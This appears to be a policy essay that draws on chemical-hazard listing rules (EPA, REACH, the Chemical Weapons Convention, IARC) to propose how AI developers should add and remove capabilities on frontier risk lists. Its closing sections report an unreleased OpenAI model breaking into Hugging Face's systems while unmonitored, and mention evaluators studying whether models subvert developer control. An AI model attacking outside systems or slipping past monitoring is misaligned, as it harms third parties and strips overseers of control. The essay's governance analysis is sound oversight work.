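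The EPA published the final rule in January 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), eleven years and two months after the first petition. Even then, most users of the solvent did not have to reduce their emissions. The EPA must set emission standards for every listed pollutant, but the law gives no deadline for setting them when a pollutant is added. The agency had never added a substance to the list before, so it also had to start work on separate rules for what should happen when one is added.

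The most useful lesson for AI developers is that a deadline achieves little if the decision-maker controls when it starts and nothing happens when it passes.

### Hazards that fit no named class

Criteria based on known dangers can miss new kinds of danger. In the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, the named classes of "substances of very high concern" cover chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and chemicals that persist and accumulate. To catch other dangers, Article 57(f) allows the EU to list a substance outside these classes if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern". The EU must make the case for each substance separately.

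In 2012 the European Chemicals Agency used this route for hexahydrophthalic anhydride, a resin hardener that can make workers' airways permanently allergic to it. Asthma is not one of the named classes, so the agency compared the harm with the harms in those classes, asking how severe and reversible it was, how it affected people's lives, and whether anyone could set a safe level of exposure. Companies argued in court that the effects were not comparable with cancer, and lost their final appeal in 2017.

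The agency used the same route in 2019 for GenX chemicals, which manufacturers had adopted to replace PFOA. GenX did not meet the numerical test for build-up in living things. But it hardly breaks down, spreads easily through water and is difficult to remove from drinking water. The agency concluded that these properties together were as worrying as those of the named classes.

A frontier risk list could use a similar provision. A capability that failed one of OpenAI's criteria could still qualify if reviewers showed, point by point, that it was as serious as one already on the list. The comparison has to be explicit, because "equivalent concern" could otherwise justify adding whatever the public was worried about that year. The provision should also not excuse weak evidence. In EU law, a substance outside the named classes still needs evidence of probable serious effects.

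### The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

Most chemical lists deal with unintended harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI misuse because its members have to consider what a hostile government or group would do with a chemical. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, mainly by how dangerous they are, whether anyone has made or used them as weapons, and how much legitimate industry needs them.

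Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful purpose and that have been used as weapons or have a high potential for such use. It includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Other chemicals that pose a significant risk go in Schedule 3 if industry makes them in large commercial quantities and in Schedule 2 if it does not. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics, so the treaty relies on declarations and inspections instead of a near-total ban.

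A dangerous chemical goes on the schedules even if it has legitimate uses, though those uses affect how strict the controls are. The same principle suits AI. Cyberattacks should be on the list even though the ability to find software flaws is valuable to the people who repair them, and the safeguards should be designed carefully to allow for that use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's schedules. Without this general rule, a government could evade the treaty by inventing a new poison. An AI developer needs a similar rule in its usage policies, so that leaving a capability off the risk list does not permit its misuse.

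The members first changed the schedules in 2019. Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents called Novichoks late in the Cold War, and one of the scientists disclosed the programme in the early 1990s. The agents stayed off the schedules, partly because governments did not want to publicise them. In 2013 the treaty organisation's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after contact with the poison.

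In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichoks. The treaty gives its executive council 90 days to make a recommendation, and the council met that deadline in January 2019. After an objection, the matter went to the full conference, which agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add the Novichoks and further agents that Russia had proposed. The changes took effect in June 2020.

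The procedure was fast once the proposal arrived, but that was about 25 years after the first public warnings, and only after an attack. Secrecy was part of the reason for the delay. It could also delay entries for AI, since someone who discovers a dangerous capability may not want to describe it in public. A developer should therefore accept confidential nominations and publish only a summary.

### How probable a hazard must be

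None of these schemes states how likely a hazard must be before listing it is worthwhile. A simple rule from decision theory does. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C the cost of listing a harmless entry, and L the loss from omitting a real one, after subtracting what it would have cost to list it. Listing wastes C if the hazard is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Omission has an expected cost of p × L. Listing is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

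p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a full entry for a harmless capability would cost $100 million in tests, safeguards and delayed releases, and omitting a real hazard would cost society an expected $1.9 billion. The developer should list the capability if the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 100 / (100 + 1,900), or 5%. It should therefore list the capability even if it is 90% confident that the hazard is not real.

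If the developer counts only its own losses and would bear 1% of the damage, L falls to $19 million and the threshold rises to 100 / 119, or about 84%. A company that reasoned correctly about its own losses could still omit most of the hazards that society would want on the list.

A provisional category lowers C because it requires research and testing but no expensive safeguards. It also gives less protection. Suppose a provisional entry costs $5 million and prevents half the loss, mainly because the developer has tests and a threat model ready when it needs them.

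| Choice | Cost if the hazard is not real | Loss if the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it off | $0 | $1,900 million |
| Provisional entry | $5 million | $950 million |
| Full entry | $100 million | $0 |

The losses in the last column are relative to a full entry. A provisional entry is better than none once p exceeds 5 / (5 + 950), or about 0.5%. Upgrading to a full entry costs another $95 million and prevents the other $950 million of loss, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 95 / (95 + 950), or about 9%.

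The provisional category therefore lowers the bar for getting onto the list in some form tenfold, but raises the bar for a full entry from 5% to 9%. That seems worthwhile. At a probability of 3%, for example, a developer who could only give the capability a full entry or leave it off would leave it off and expect to lose $57 million. With a provisional category, the expected loss is about $33 million.

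The rule works poorly when L is enormous. If omitting a capability could cost $1 trillion and listing it costs $100 million, the threshold is one in 10,000, and nobody can distinguish that from one in 100,000 for an unprecedented danger. Almost any frightening story would then qualify. C also rises as the list gets longer. The formula works best as a check on whether a demand for evidence is reasonable. Near-certainty is far too much to ask when the possible loss is many times the cost of listing, but the formula cannot replace a minimum standard of evidence.

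### Admitting an AI capability

The following procedure is a proposal that draws on these cases.

Anyone should be able to nominate a capability, including employees, outside researchers, governments and rival companies. The Stockholm Convention accepts proposals only from governments, which makes sense for a treaty but would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a new AI danger. Open nomination also partly compensates for a developer's incentive to count only its own losses. Some nominators will have selfish motives. The solvent makers probably did, but the EPA could still check their emission estimates.

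A nomination should start a review if it names the capability, describes a severe harm that could result, and includes either a coherent account of how the harm would happen, even if some steps are assumptions, or a documented incident or test result that suggests the danger. This is deliberately less than an entry requires, because reviewers grade the evidence during the review. Under the grading scheme proposed earlier, a grade of Possible would justify a provisional entry, and a grade of Probable or higher would justify a full one. Reviewers should reject a repeat nomination that contains nothing new.

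The developer should publish its decision and reasons within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention's council made a recommendation in that time on a highly contentious political subject. The EPA's 18 months would be far too long, given that OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to a possible Critical one in six months. Ninety days is too short for a new trial with human participants, so reviewers would have to judge existing evidence and leave new trials to the provisional stage.

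The deadline should run from the date the nomination arrives. The developer could have 14 days to ask for missing information, but asking should not extend the deadline. If the developer misses the deadline, the capability should enter the provisional category automatically, so that delay no longer keeps capabilities off the list. The developer could still prevent activists from filling the category with weak nominations by rejecting those nominations on time, with a short explanation.

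A full entry should have its own deadline, perhaps six months, for setting capability thresholds and deciding which safeguards they trigger. Without one, the entry could end up like 1-bromopropane, which the US EPA added to its list of hazardous air pollutants in 2022 without setting a deadline for reducing emissions.

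## Removing an entry

Regulators take substances off chemical lists for five main reasons:

1. New studies, or a closer look at the old ones, overturned the evidence.
2. The mechanism does not operate in humans. Animals got cancer, but by a process that people do not share.
3. Exposure has ended, or is too low to hurt anyone.
4. The criteria changed, or a court corrected the way an agency read them.
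5. Another regime took over, so different rules now control the danger.

The reason for removing a substance indicates how much danger remains. If the evidence no longer holds up or the mechanism is irrelevant to people, the substance was probably never much of a hazard to them. If exposure has fallen, the criteria have changed or another regime now covers the substance, it may be as hazardous as before, and someone still has to monitor it.

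### Coffee and titanium dioxide

Coffee is a simple case of a classification overturned by new evidence. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 1991 because some studies had linked it to bladder cancer. In 2016 a new working group reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found no consistent link. Coffee drinkers in the older studies often smoked too, which may explain the earlier results. IARC moved coffee to Group 3, "not classifiable". Under its current rules, IARC reconsiders an old classification only if new evidence justifies it.

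Titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and plastics, came off an EU list without new evidence about cancer. In 2019 the European Commission decided to classify some powdered forms as suspected human carcinogens when inhaled. It relied on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, which had given decisive weight to a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing large amounts of the dust.

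The EU's General Court annulled titanium dioxide's classification on 23 November 2022. A rat's lungs can become so full of dust that they can no longer clear it, and tumours that appear in this state may be poor evidence of the risk at lower doses. The committee had used the density of single particles to calculate how full the lungs were. But the particles clump together, and clumps take up more room for the same weight, so the court concluded that the committee had underestimated how full the lungs were. The court also held that EU law allows this classification only for a substance with an intrinsic property of causing cancer. The tumours depended on large quantities of particles of a certain size building up in the lungs, which the court did not consider an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide.

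France and the Commission appealed, and the classification stayed in force until the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 1 August 2025. The higher court thought the General Court had exceeded its role in part of its scientific reasoning, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it calculated the overload. It did not need to settle the argument about intrinsic properties.

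The two courts decided only that the committee's reasoning could not support the listing of titanium dioxide. Neither found that the substance was safe, and IARC still classifies it as possibly carcinogenic. If a developer finds a similar flaw in the test that put an AI capability on its list, it should move the capability to the provisional category while reviewers grade the remaining evidence. It should not drop the capability altogether, because a flawed test does not show that the capability is safe.

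### Saccharin

Saccharin causes tumours in rats, and the agencies that removed it from their lists never denied this. In the clearest experiments, two generations of rats ate sodium saccharin, so the second generation was also exposed around birth. Male rats developed more bladder tumours than females. The increase in tumours was significant only when saccharin made up more than 3% of the diet, according to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010). That is about 1,500 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. IARC's *Saccharin and its salts* (1999) cites a survey from the early 1980s in which American consumers of saccharin averaged less than half a milligram per kilogram, roughly one three-thousandth as much.

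The US Food and Drug Administration proposed in April 1977 to ban saccharin as a food additive, after a Canadian study confirmed two earlier ones. The public objected loudly. That November, Congress blocked the ban for two years and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. It later extended the delay several times. The National Toxicology Program (NTP) listed saccharin in its Report on Carcinogens in 1981 as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 1987. California listed sodium saccharin in 1988 and saccharin itself in 1989.

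The leading explanation for the tumours is that large doses of sodium saccharin cause a gritty solid containing calcium phosphate to form in rat urine. The grit damages the bladder lining, cells multiply to repair it, and the constant multiplication eventually leads to tumours. Human urine has a different composition, so this process should not occur in people.

One set of experiments supports this explanation particularly well. All forms of saccharin turn into the same ion in urine, yet sodium saccharin made bladder cells multiply much faster than the acid form or other salts did. If the ion itself caused the damage, all the forms should have had similar effects.

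The studies of people were mostly reassuring. *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002) reviewed more than 20 that compared bladder cancer patients with other people. In the largest, with about 3,000 patients and 5,800 others, men who had used artificial sweeteners had almost the same odds of bladder cancer as men who had not (an odds ratio of 0.99), and the ratio for women was 1.07. Some groups of heavy users had higher odds, but a Canadian study found an increase in different groups. Krowech and colleagues concluded that either the associations were not causal or saccharin was a weak carcinogen. They noted that nobody had adequately studied people exposed as newborns, the age at which rats were most vulnerable.

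IARC moved saccharin to Group 3 in 1999. It still considered the evidence that sodium saccharin causes cancer in animals sufficient, but judged the mechanism irrelevant to people.

The American decision was closer. In 1996 the NTP revised its criteria to allow evidence about mechanism to outweigh animal tumours, and the Calorie Control Council, an industry group, asked it to reconsider saccharin. Two panels of government scientists voted to remove saccharin, by 7 to 3 and 6 to 2. A panel of outside experts voted 4 to 3 to keep it. The NTP's director sided with the government panels, and saccharin was removed from the report in May 2000. The NTP acknowledged that it was "impossible to absolutely conclude that it poses no threat to human health".

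Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, called the removal a serious mistake. In CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, he argued that saccharin had caused cancer in several other organs in animals and made other carcinogens more potent. Krowech and colleagues also thought researchers had not adequately proved any explanation of the rat tumours and had barely studied the alternatives. These are fair reasons for the close vote, but the removal also relied on the fact that decades of heavy use had produced no clear increase in human bladder cancer.

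Removal from one list did not remove saccharin from the others. On 15 December 2000, Congress voted to repeal the warning label, and President Clinton signed the repeal six days later, according to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin*. California had listed saccharin only because its law required it to copy IARC and the NTP, so the state removed it on 6 April 2001, according to OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001). But the state's own experts had listed sodium saccharin, the form in most diet drinks, and it stayed on the list until they reviewed the evidence themselves. The state removed it on 17 January 2003, according to OEHHA's *Sodium Saccharin Delisted from the List of Chemicals* (2003). The EPA kept saccharin on its hazardous waste list until January 2011, although a suspected cancer risk had been its only reason for listing it.

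Listing saccharin as a carcinogen was not necessarily an error. Kenneth Olden, whose institute published the report that listed it, told reporters that the listing had been "a prudent, protective step" when the findings of tumours in rats were new, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. A developer that treats every removal from its risk list as an admission of error will be slow to remove capabilities.

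### How the Clean Air Act treats missing data

Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA must add a substance to the list of hazardous air pollutants if it may reasonably be anticipated to cause harm (*American Forest & Paper Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*). To delete one, the agency needs "adequate data" to determine that the substance may *not* reasonably be anticipated to cause harm. If scientists know too little about a substance to make either judgement, its status does not change.

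EPA (2005) does not require absolute certainty to delete a substance from its list. Strong evidence of low exposure can make up for some doubt about toxicity, and strong evidence of low toxicity can make up for some doubt about exposure. But the petitioner must resolve any critical uncertainty caused by missing information.

The EPA applied the test to methyl ethyl ketone (MEK), a solvent used in coatings and adhesives. The American Chemistry Council petitioned to delete it in November 1996, and the EPA did so in December 2005. At the worst site, the modelled average concentration just outside the fence was 1.2 milligrams per cubic metre. The agency's reference level, an estimate of what people can breathe every day for life without appreciable risk, was 5 milligrams. But in 1992 the reference level had been 1 milligram, which the worst site would have slightly exceeded. The deletion therefore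 depended as much on a reassessment of the toxicity data as on the low emissions.

There was also no standard two-year cancer study of MEK in animals, and in its own toxicology file the EPA called the data "inadequate" for judging whether MEK could cause cancer in people. The agency relied instead on mostly negative tests for genetic damage and on MEK's chemical structure. Early results had suggested that a related solvent, MIBK, was weakly carcinogenic in rodents, which the EPA attributed to MIBK's branched carbon chain. MEK's chain is straight, like that of acetone, which causes little concern. Three outside reviewers agreed with the analysis.

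This was a reasonable inference, but it shows that "adequate data" leaves room for judgement. Missing data keep a substance on the list only if the agency thinks they matter.

Opponents of the deletion also argued that emissions might rise afterwards, because one plant emitted about 500 tons a year but had permission to emit 2,200. The EPA replied that it had to consider current emissions. It had taken the same position on caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon, which *Hazardous Air Pollutant List; Modification* (EPA, 1996) deleted after a 1993 petition. The agency argued that if hypothetical future plants counted, nobody could ever delete anything. EPA (1998) then removed caprolactam from a second list, of hazardous substances.

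The EPA does consider future emissions if it has information about particular sites. It did so in May 2001, when it refused to delete methanol. The paper industry's trade association challenged the refusal in court and lost in 2002.

The argument about hypothetical plants is weaker for AI, because a leak of a model's weights could multiply exposure in a day. A developer therefore has to consider future exposure when it removes a capability from the list.

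A few months before the EPA deleted MEK from its air pollutant list, a court had ordered the agency to remove MEK from a public register of factory emissions, which had been its main source of data on how much MEK companies released. The EPA said that it could put MEK back on the list if emissions rose significantly, and that it would estimate them from sales and consumption data. A developer creates the same problem for itself if it stops testing for a capability after taking it off its risk list, because it loses the results that would show whether the removal was a mistake.

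### Does indirect harm count?

The register was the Toxics Release Inventory, which communities can use to find out what nearby factories release. In 1996, the American Chemistry Council had asked the EPA to remove MEK from it. According to the EPA's *Delisting of Methyl Ethyl Ketone*, the agency refused in 1998 because MEK helps form ozone in the lower atmosphere, and ozone harms people. The agency did not argue that MEK itself was toxic enough to qualify.

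A federal appeals court rejected this argument on 10 May 2005. In *American Chemistry Council v. Johnson*, Judge Williams (2005) held that a chemical on the register must "cause harm via exposure" to that chemical. The EPA had defined toxicity as the potential to harm living systems, which would cover almost anything, and its lawyer conceded that this reading would allow the agency to list water. The judge also considered the register's purpose of helping communities prepare for nearby releases, whereas ozone can form from MEK hundreds of miles from the factory.

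Much of the harm from persuasion is indirect too. If a chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his heart medicine, he is both the person exposed and the victim. If it persuades him to attack a neighbour, the neighbour may never have used the chatbot, and the harm depends on the man's own decision. When the EPA refused the petition, it asked whether there was a line from exposure to harm "unbroken by any intervening causes". Lawyers often treat a person's free and deliberate act as such a cause.

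A rule that excludes harms that depend on human choices would remove far more than persuasion from a frontier risk list. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon does no damage until that person decides to use the weapon, and most AI-assisted cyberattacks also depend on someone's decision to attack. A developer that lists these capabilities cannot consistently exclude persuasion on the grounds that its harms are indirect.

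The ruling also interprets one statute, and it left the ozone problem to other rules. FMLink's *EPA removes MEK from list of air pollutants* (2006) notes that MEK remained regulated as a volatile organic compound, the class of chemicals that contribute to ozone. When the EPA removed MEK from the hazardous air pollutant list later in 2005, it likewise left ozone to the part of the Clean Air Act that covers it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to another regime taking over, and it worked because the other rules already existed.

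The judge's worry about listing water applies to AI, because any general ability, such as writing clearly, contributes to some harm somewhere. The grading scheme proposed earlier avoids this problem by requiring a threat model, which excludes clear writing without excluding every harm that involves a human decision.

### A proposed standard for removal

These cases suggest four requirements for removing a capability from a frontier risk list. The developer should publish:

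1. A reason, chosen from the five.
2. Evidence for that reason at least as strong as the evidence that justified the listing.
3. The place where it will handle any remaining risk, such as a provisional category or a named policy, and what that policy can do.
4. The conditions under which the capability will return to the list, and the tests that would detect them.

The kind of evidence depends on the reason.

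| Reason | What it means for an AI capability | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence overturned | Better tests do not find the ability or the uplift that led to the listing | Trials at least as large and realistic as the originals, using current models and tools, and grounds for expecting the result to hold for foreseeable ones |
| Mechanism irrelevant | Models pass the test, but the skill it measures does not lead to severe harm in the world | A demonstrated obstacle at a particular step of the threat model |
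| Exposure ended or harmless | The target has disappeared, or lasting defences protect it | Proof that this would remain true if the model's weights leaked |
| Criteria changed | The list no longer covers this kind of harm | The criterion that the capability fails, and the result of applying the same criteria to every other entry |
| Another regime took over | Other rules control the same risk | Proof that those rules are already in force and cover the same harms |

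In AI, overturning the evidence for an entry will rarely be enough to remove it, because a reassuring trial covers only models that developers will soon replace. An obstacle that blocks the route to harm in the threat model can last longer. Suppose a developer listed voice cloning because criminals could use it to empty bank accounts on a huge scale. If banks stopped accepting voices as proof of identity, better cloning would no longer give criminals access to accounts, even if the model's weights leaked. The developer could then remove the entry, provided the threat model contained no other route to severe harm. Restricting a model to the developer's own staff, by contrast, would justify lighter safeguards for that model but not removing the capability from the list.

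The second requirement follows from the reasoning that justifies listing. In the earlier worked example, a developer without a provisional category should list a capability once there is a 5% chance that the hazard is real. It should therefore remove the capability only when it is more than 95% confident that there is no hazard. Failing to find new evidence of danger will seldom justify that much confidence.

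A provisional category makes the decision easier. With the same figures, the developer should move a full entry to the provisional category when the probability falls below about 9%, and drop it entirely only below about 0.5%. Most entries that leave the full list should therefore become provisional rather than be dropped.

### OpenAI's removals of persuasion and nuclear weapons

OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the new criteria, one of the five reasons for removing an entry. But OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so it only partly met the first requirement. It published no evidence for the decision, such as a trial, a revised threat model or an estimate of the worst plausible harm.

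OpenAI did better at explaining how it would handle the risk after removal, naming its usage rules, research and misuse investigations, although none of these can hold up a release. It promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns "significant new information", but it does not say what information would lead it to relist persuasion.

OpenAI's later governance framework lists harmful manipulation, but it came thirteen months after the removal, so it doesn't support the claim that another regime had already taken over.

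OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons comes much closer to the standard. Its reason, that much of the necessary information is classified, points to the criterion of measurability. OpenAI also placed the risk in a Research Category and kept the models' refusals in force. It committed to reviewing each Research Category periodically. Its Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can recommend changes, and a category can later become a Tracked Category.

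The evidence is the weak point in OpenAI's decision to demote nuclear weapons, which it made partly because the data were secret. Under the Clean Air Act, a substance would stay on the list if critical data were missing. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, but published no analysis of how much a model could help someone overcome them. This would be a poor basis for removing the entry completely, but it is more acceptable for a demotion, since research and refusals continued. Even so, OpenAI should have specified what finding would restore the full entry.

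OpenAI could have treated persuasion the same way by moving it to a Research Category, continuing to publish a persuasion score for each major model, and promising to reconsider if a model outperformed skilled human persuaders by a stated margin. This would have taken little extra work, because OpenAI already had tests and said it would continue the research.

### Would the list grow without end?

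If developers can add a capability on modest evidence but need strong evidence to remove it, mistaken entries will accumulate. Each one uses money and attention. A needless entry can also push people towards something worse. FMLink reports that when the EPA delisted the solvent MEK, the agency expected some companies to switch to MEK from more toxic solvents.

Yet a demanding test for deletion does not always produce a longer list, because length also depends on how quickly entries are added. The EPA was slow both to add to its list of hazardous air pollutants and to delete from it. Between 1990 and 2021 it deleted caprolactam and MEK and added nothing. If a developer adds one capability every two years and removes 5% of its entries each year, the list will level off at about ten entries, where removals also average one every two years. If it removes only 1% a year, the list will level off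 at about 50, which is far too many for a team that must test every entry on each major model.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to make removal nearly impossible, and also a reason to let anyone petition for it, as the Clean Air Act does. The sweetener and solvent industries had a financial interest in their petitions, but they also had a reason to collect the evidence regulators needed. AI developers have a similar interest in shortening their own lists, and it is reasonable to expect them to pay for the evidence.

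Demotion should keep the full list short even if complete removals are rare. The provisional category might become long, but in the worked example a provisional entry costs $5 million and a full one $100 million, so twenty provisional entries would cost as much as one full entry. If the provisional entries became too expensive, the developer could test the least likely dangers less often before dropping any.

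## Who decides and when the list is reviewed

Even good criteria may have little effect if the company burdened by a listing also judges whether the capability meets them. Chemical regulators mostly separate the two roles, but they differ in who makes the judgement and in what outsiders can do if they think it is wrong.

### IARC's working groups

IARC's staff organise its cancer reviews but take no part in the verdicts. They recruit a new working group for each volume of the Monographs, mostly by searching the literature for scientists who have published on the agents under review. Members of the public have also been able to nominate experts since 2006.

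Before inviting anyone, IARC asks candidates to declare their jobs, consulting, expert-witness fees, research funding and relevant public statements. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report anything missing. Nobody may lobby the participants, and members should not take paid work related to the agents under review until the full volume is published.

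When an expert has knowledge the group needs but also a conflict of interest, IARC can bring them in as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion and may help describe how people are exposed to the agent, but they don't write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. The same role would suit AI well, because the people who know most about an unreleased model nearly always work for the company that built it. They could present the evidence and answer questions while others graded the evidence.

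One of critics' two main complaints about the working groups is that members may end up judging their own research, since IARC picks people who have studied the agent. As a safeguard, IARC requires someone unconnected with a study to write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it. IARC also says that decades of experience show the overwhelming majority of members to be objective, but IARC's director at the time co-wrote the paper it cites for this.

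The other complaint is about secrecy, and it grew after the glyphosate verdict. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of that working group had known of unpublished results from a large study of American farmers, which found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Reuters also said the group had removed several reassuring statements about animal studies from its draft. IARC replied that its groups rely on published evidence and that drafts change because scientists debate them.

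The first reply is reasonable. A rule against unpublished data stops a member from relying on results that nobody else can check, although it can also exclude the largest study on the subject. The second reply is less convincing. IARC does not release drafts because they could give a misleading impression of the consensus, but its rules do not require a consensus to be unanimous. Readers of the final volume therefore see the group's reasons but may not learn how close the decision was. The American panels that voted on saccharin published their counts, which gave readers a good idea of how settled the question was.

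### How IARC chooses what to review

IARC has convened an advisory group about every five years since 1984 to recommend agents for review. Scientists and government agencies can nominate agents, and since 2003 the public can too. The advisers explain their recommendations in a report. The latest group met in March 2024 to set priorities for 2025 to 2029.

IARC then chooses from the recommended agents according to public health priorities and the studies available. It can also evaluate agents that are not on the priority list when a hazard emerges suddenly or an earlier evaluation urgently needs review.

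Once IARC has chosen an agent, it takes about 21 months to go from announcing the review to publishing the full volume. The announcement comes about a year before the meeting and the volume about nine months after it, although a summary appears within two to four weeks of the meeting. An agent can wait even longer to be reviewed. Advisers gave aspartame high priority in 2019, but a working group didn't review it until 2023.

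### Decisions that people can challenge in court

IARC has no formal appeal process, and it arguably has less need of one because its classifications have no legal force of their own. In the EU, where classifications do have legal force, a member state or a company can propose one, but a company that wants to change an existing entry must go through a member state. The European Chemicals Agency publishes the proposal for comment. National governments nominate the members of its risk assessment committee, which has 18 months to give an opinion. The European Commission then decides, and companies directly affected by the decision can challenge it in court.

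The titanium dioxide case shows that this right is valuable but can take years to exercise. The courts found a flaw in the committee's reasoning, and the final ruling came nearly six years after the Commission's decision.

The US rules on hazardous air pollutants give outsiders more recourse. If the EPA refuses a petition, the petitioner can go to a federal appeals court, as the paper industry did over methanol. If the agency misses its 18-month deadline, someone can sue to force an answer. But opponents of a new entry generally can't challenge it in court until the EPA issues emission standards for the pollutant.

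That last rule is worth copying because it lets the list grow without a legal fight over each entry and postpones disputes until an entry starts to cost somebody money. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's product teams could contest an entry once it triggered expensive safeguards, but not while it required only research and testing.

### Who decides at the AI companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

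The separate governance framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators is more specific about changes. Only the advisory group, executive leadership and five named officers, such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose an update. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", which may not mean approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so outsiders can object only afterwards. It may consult external experts but does not have to.

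Google says less about who decides. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review each new version of its framework. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, and the review can change the risk domains. In practice, updates have been more frequent, with the four versions up to April 2026 coming out about nine, eight and seven months apart.

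The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to keep a record of changes. They must also give the Commission's AI Office access to their frameworks, so a regulator can see more than the public does. The EU AI Act adds two ways for outsiders to raise concerns, though neither gives them a right to have a new category considered. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk from a particular model, and companies that build products on a model can report a suspected breach of the law.

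| List | Who decides | Can outsiders propose a change? | What evidence can they see? | Can they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Independent working group | Yes, anyone | Published studies and reasons, but not drafts | No |
| EU classification | Commission, after a committee's opinion | Governments and companies | The proposal, comments and opinion | Yes, if directly affected |
| US air pollutants | EPA | Yes, anyone | The public record of the decision | Yes, but additions only later |
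| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by staff | No | What the company publishes | No |
| Google | Internal bodies | No stated route | What the company publishes | No |

The companies have some good reasons for keeping these decisions inside, since part of the evidence would help attackers and few outsiders know the models well enough to judge it. Those reasons justify restricting who sees the evidence, but not barring outside scientists from submitting proposals and getting written answers, which would reveal no secrets.

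### OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, sixteen months after the last version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced that it would change the document. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, while Axios reported a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. Two things prompted the announcement: the break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models, and the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

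The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above a certain capability level uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations.

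The planned revision seems more about safeguards than about the list. OpenAI said it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It did not mention persuasion, or adding or removing a category.

The incident does bear on the list, though. Cybersecurity was already a full entry, so the framework covered Astra's skills. But a model attacking another company's systems during a test is a different kind of problem, closer to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI places in its Research Categories. Anyone reviewing the whole list would have to consider whether those two still belong there.

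No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 list still stands. OpenAI applied the existing framework when it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. Four weeks later, it published early guidelines for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release. That may hint at how the new framework will look.

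It is also unclear who is revising OpenAI's framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the preparedness team's disbandment in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The Next Web treats the disbandment as fact. If the report is right, OpenAI split up the people who knew the framework best shortly before deciding to revise it.

When events force a review, nobody has to argue about whether the danger is hypothetical. But the review starts only after something has gone wrong, and it tends to concentrate on that problem. In this case the company also changed its practices months before the document came out, so outsiders have had to piece together the current rules from a series of blog posts.

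### Do the embedded assessors have a say?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This is the closest either has come to independent judgement like IARC's, so it matters whether the evaluators can influence the list.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, a condition that resembles IARC's conflict rules. Anthropic describes the evaluators' job as sharing evidence and conclusions about the risks of building its models. Their work could inform a decision about the list, but this role does not give them a vote on it.

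OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
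- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

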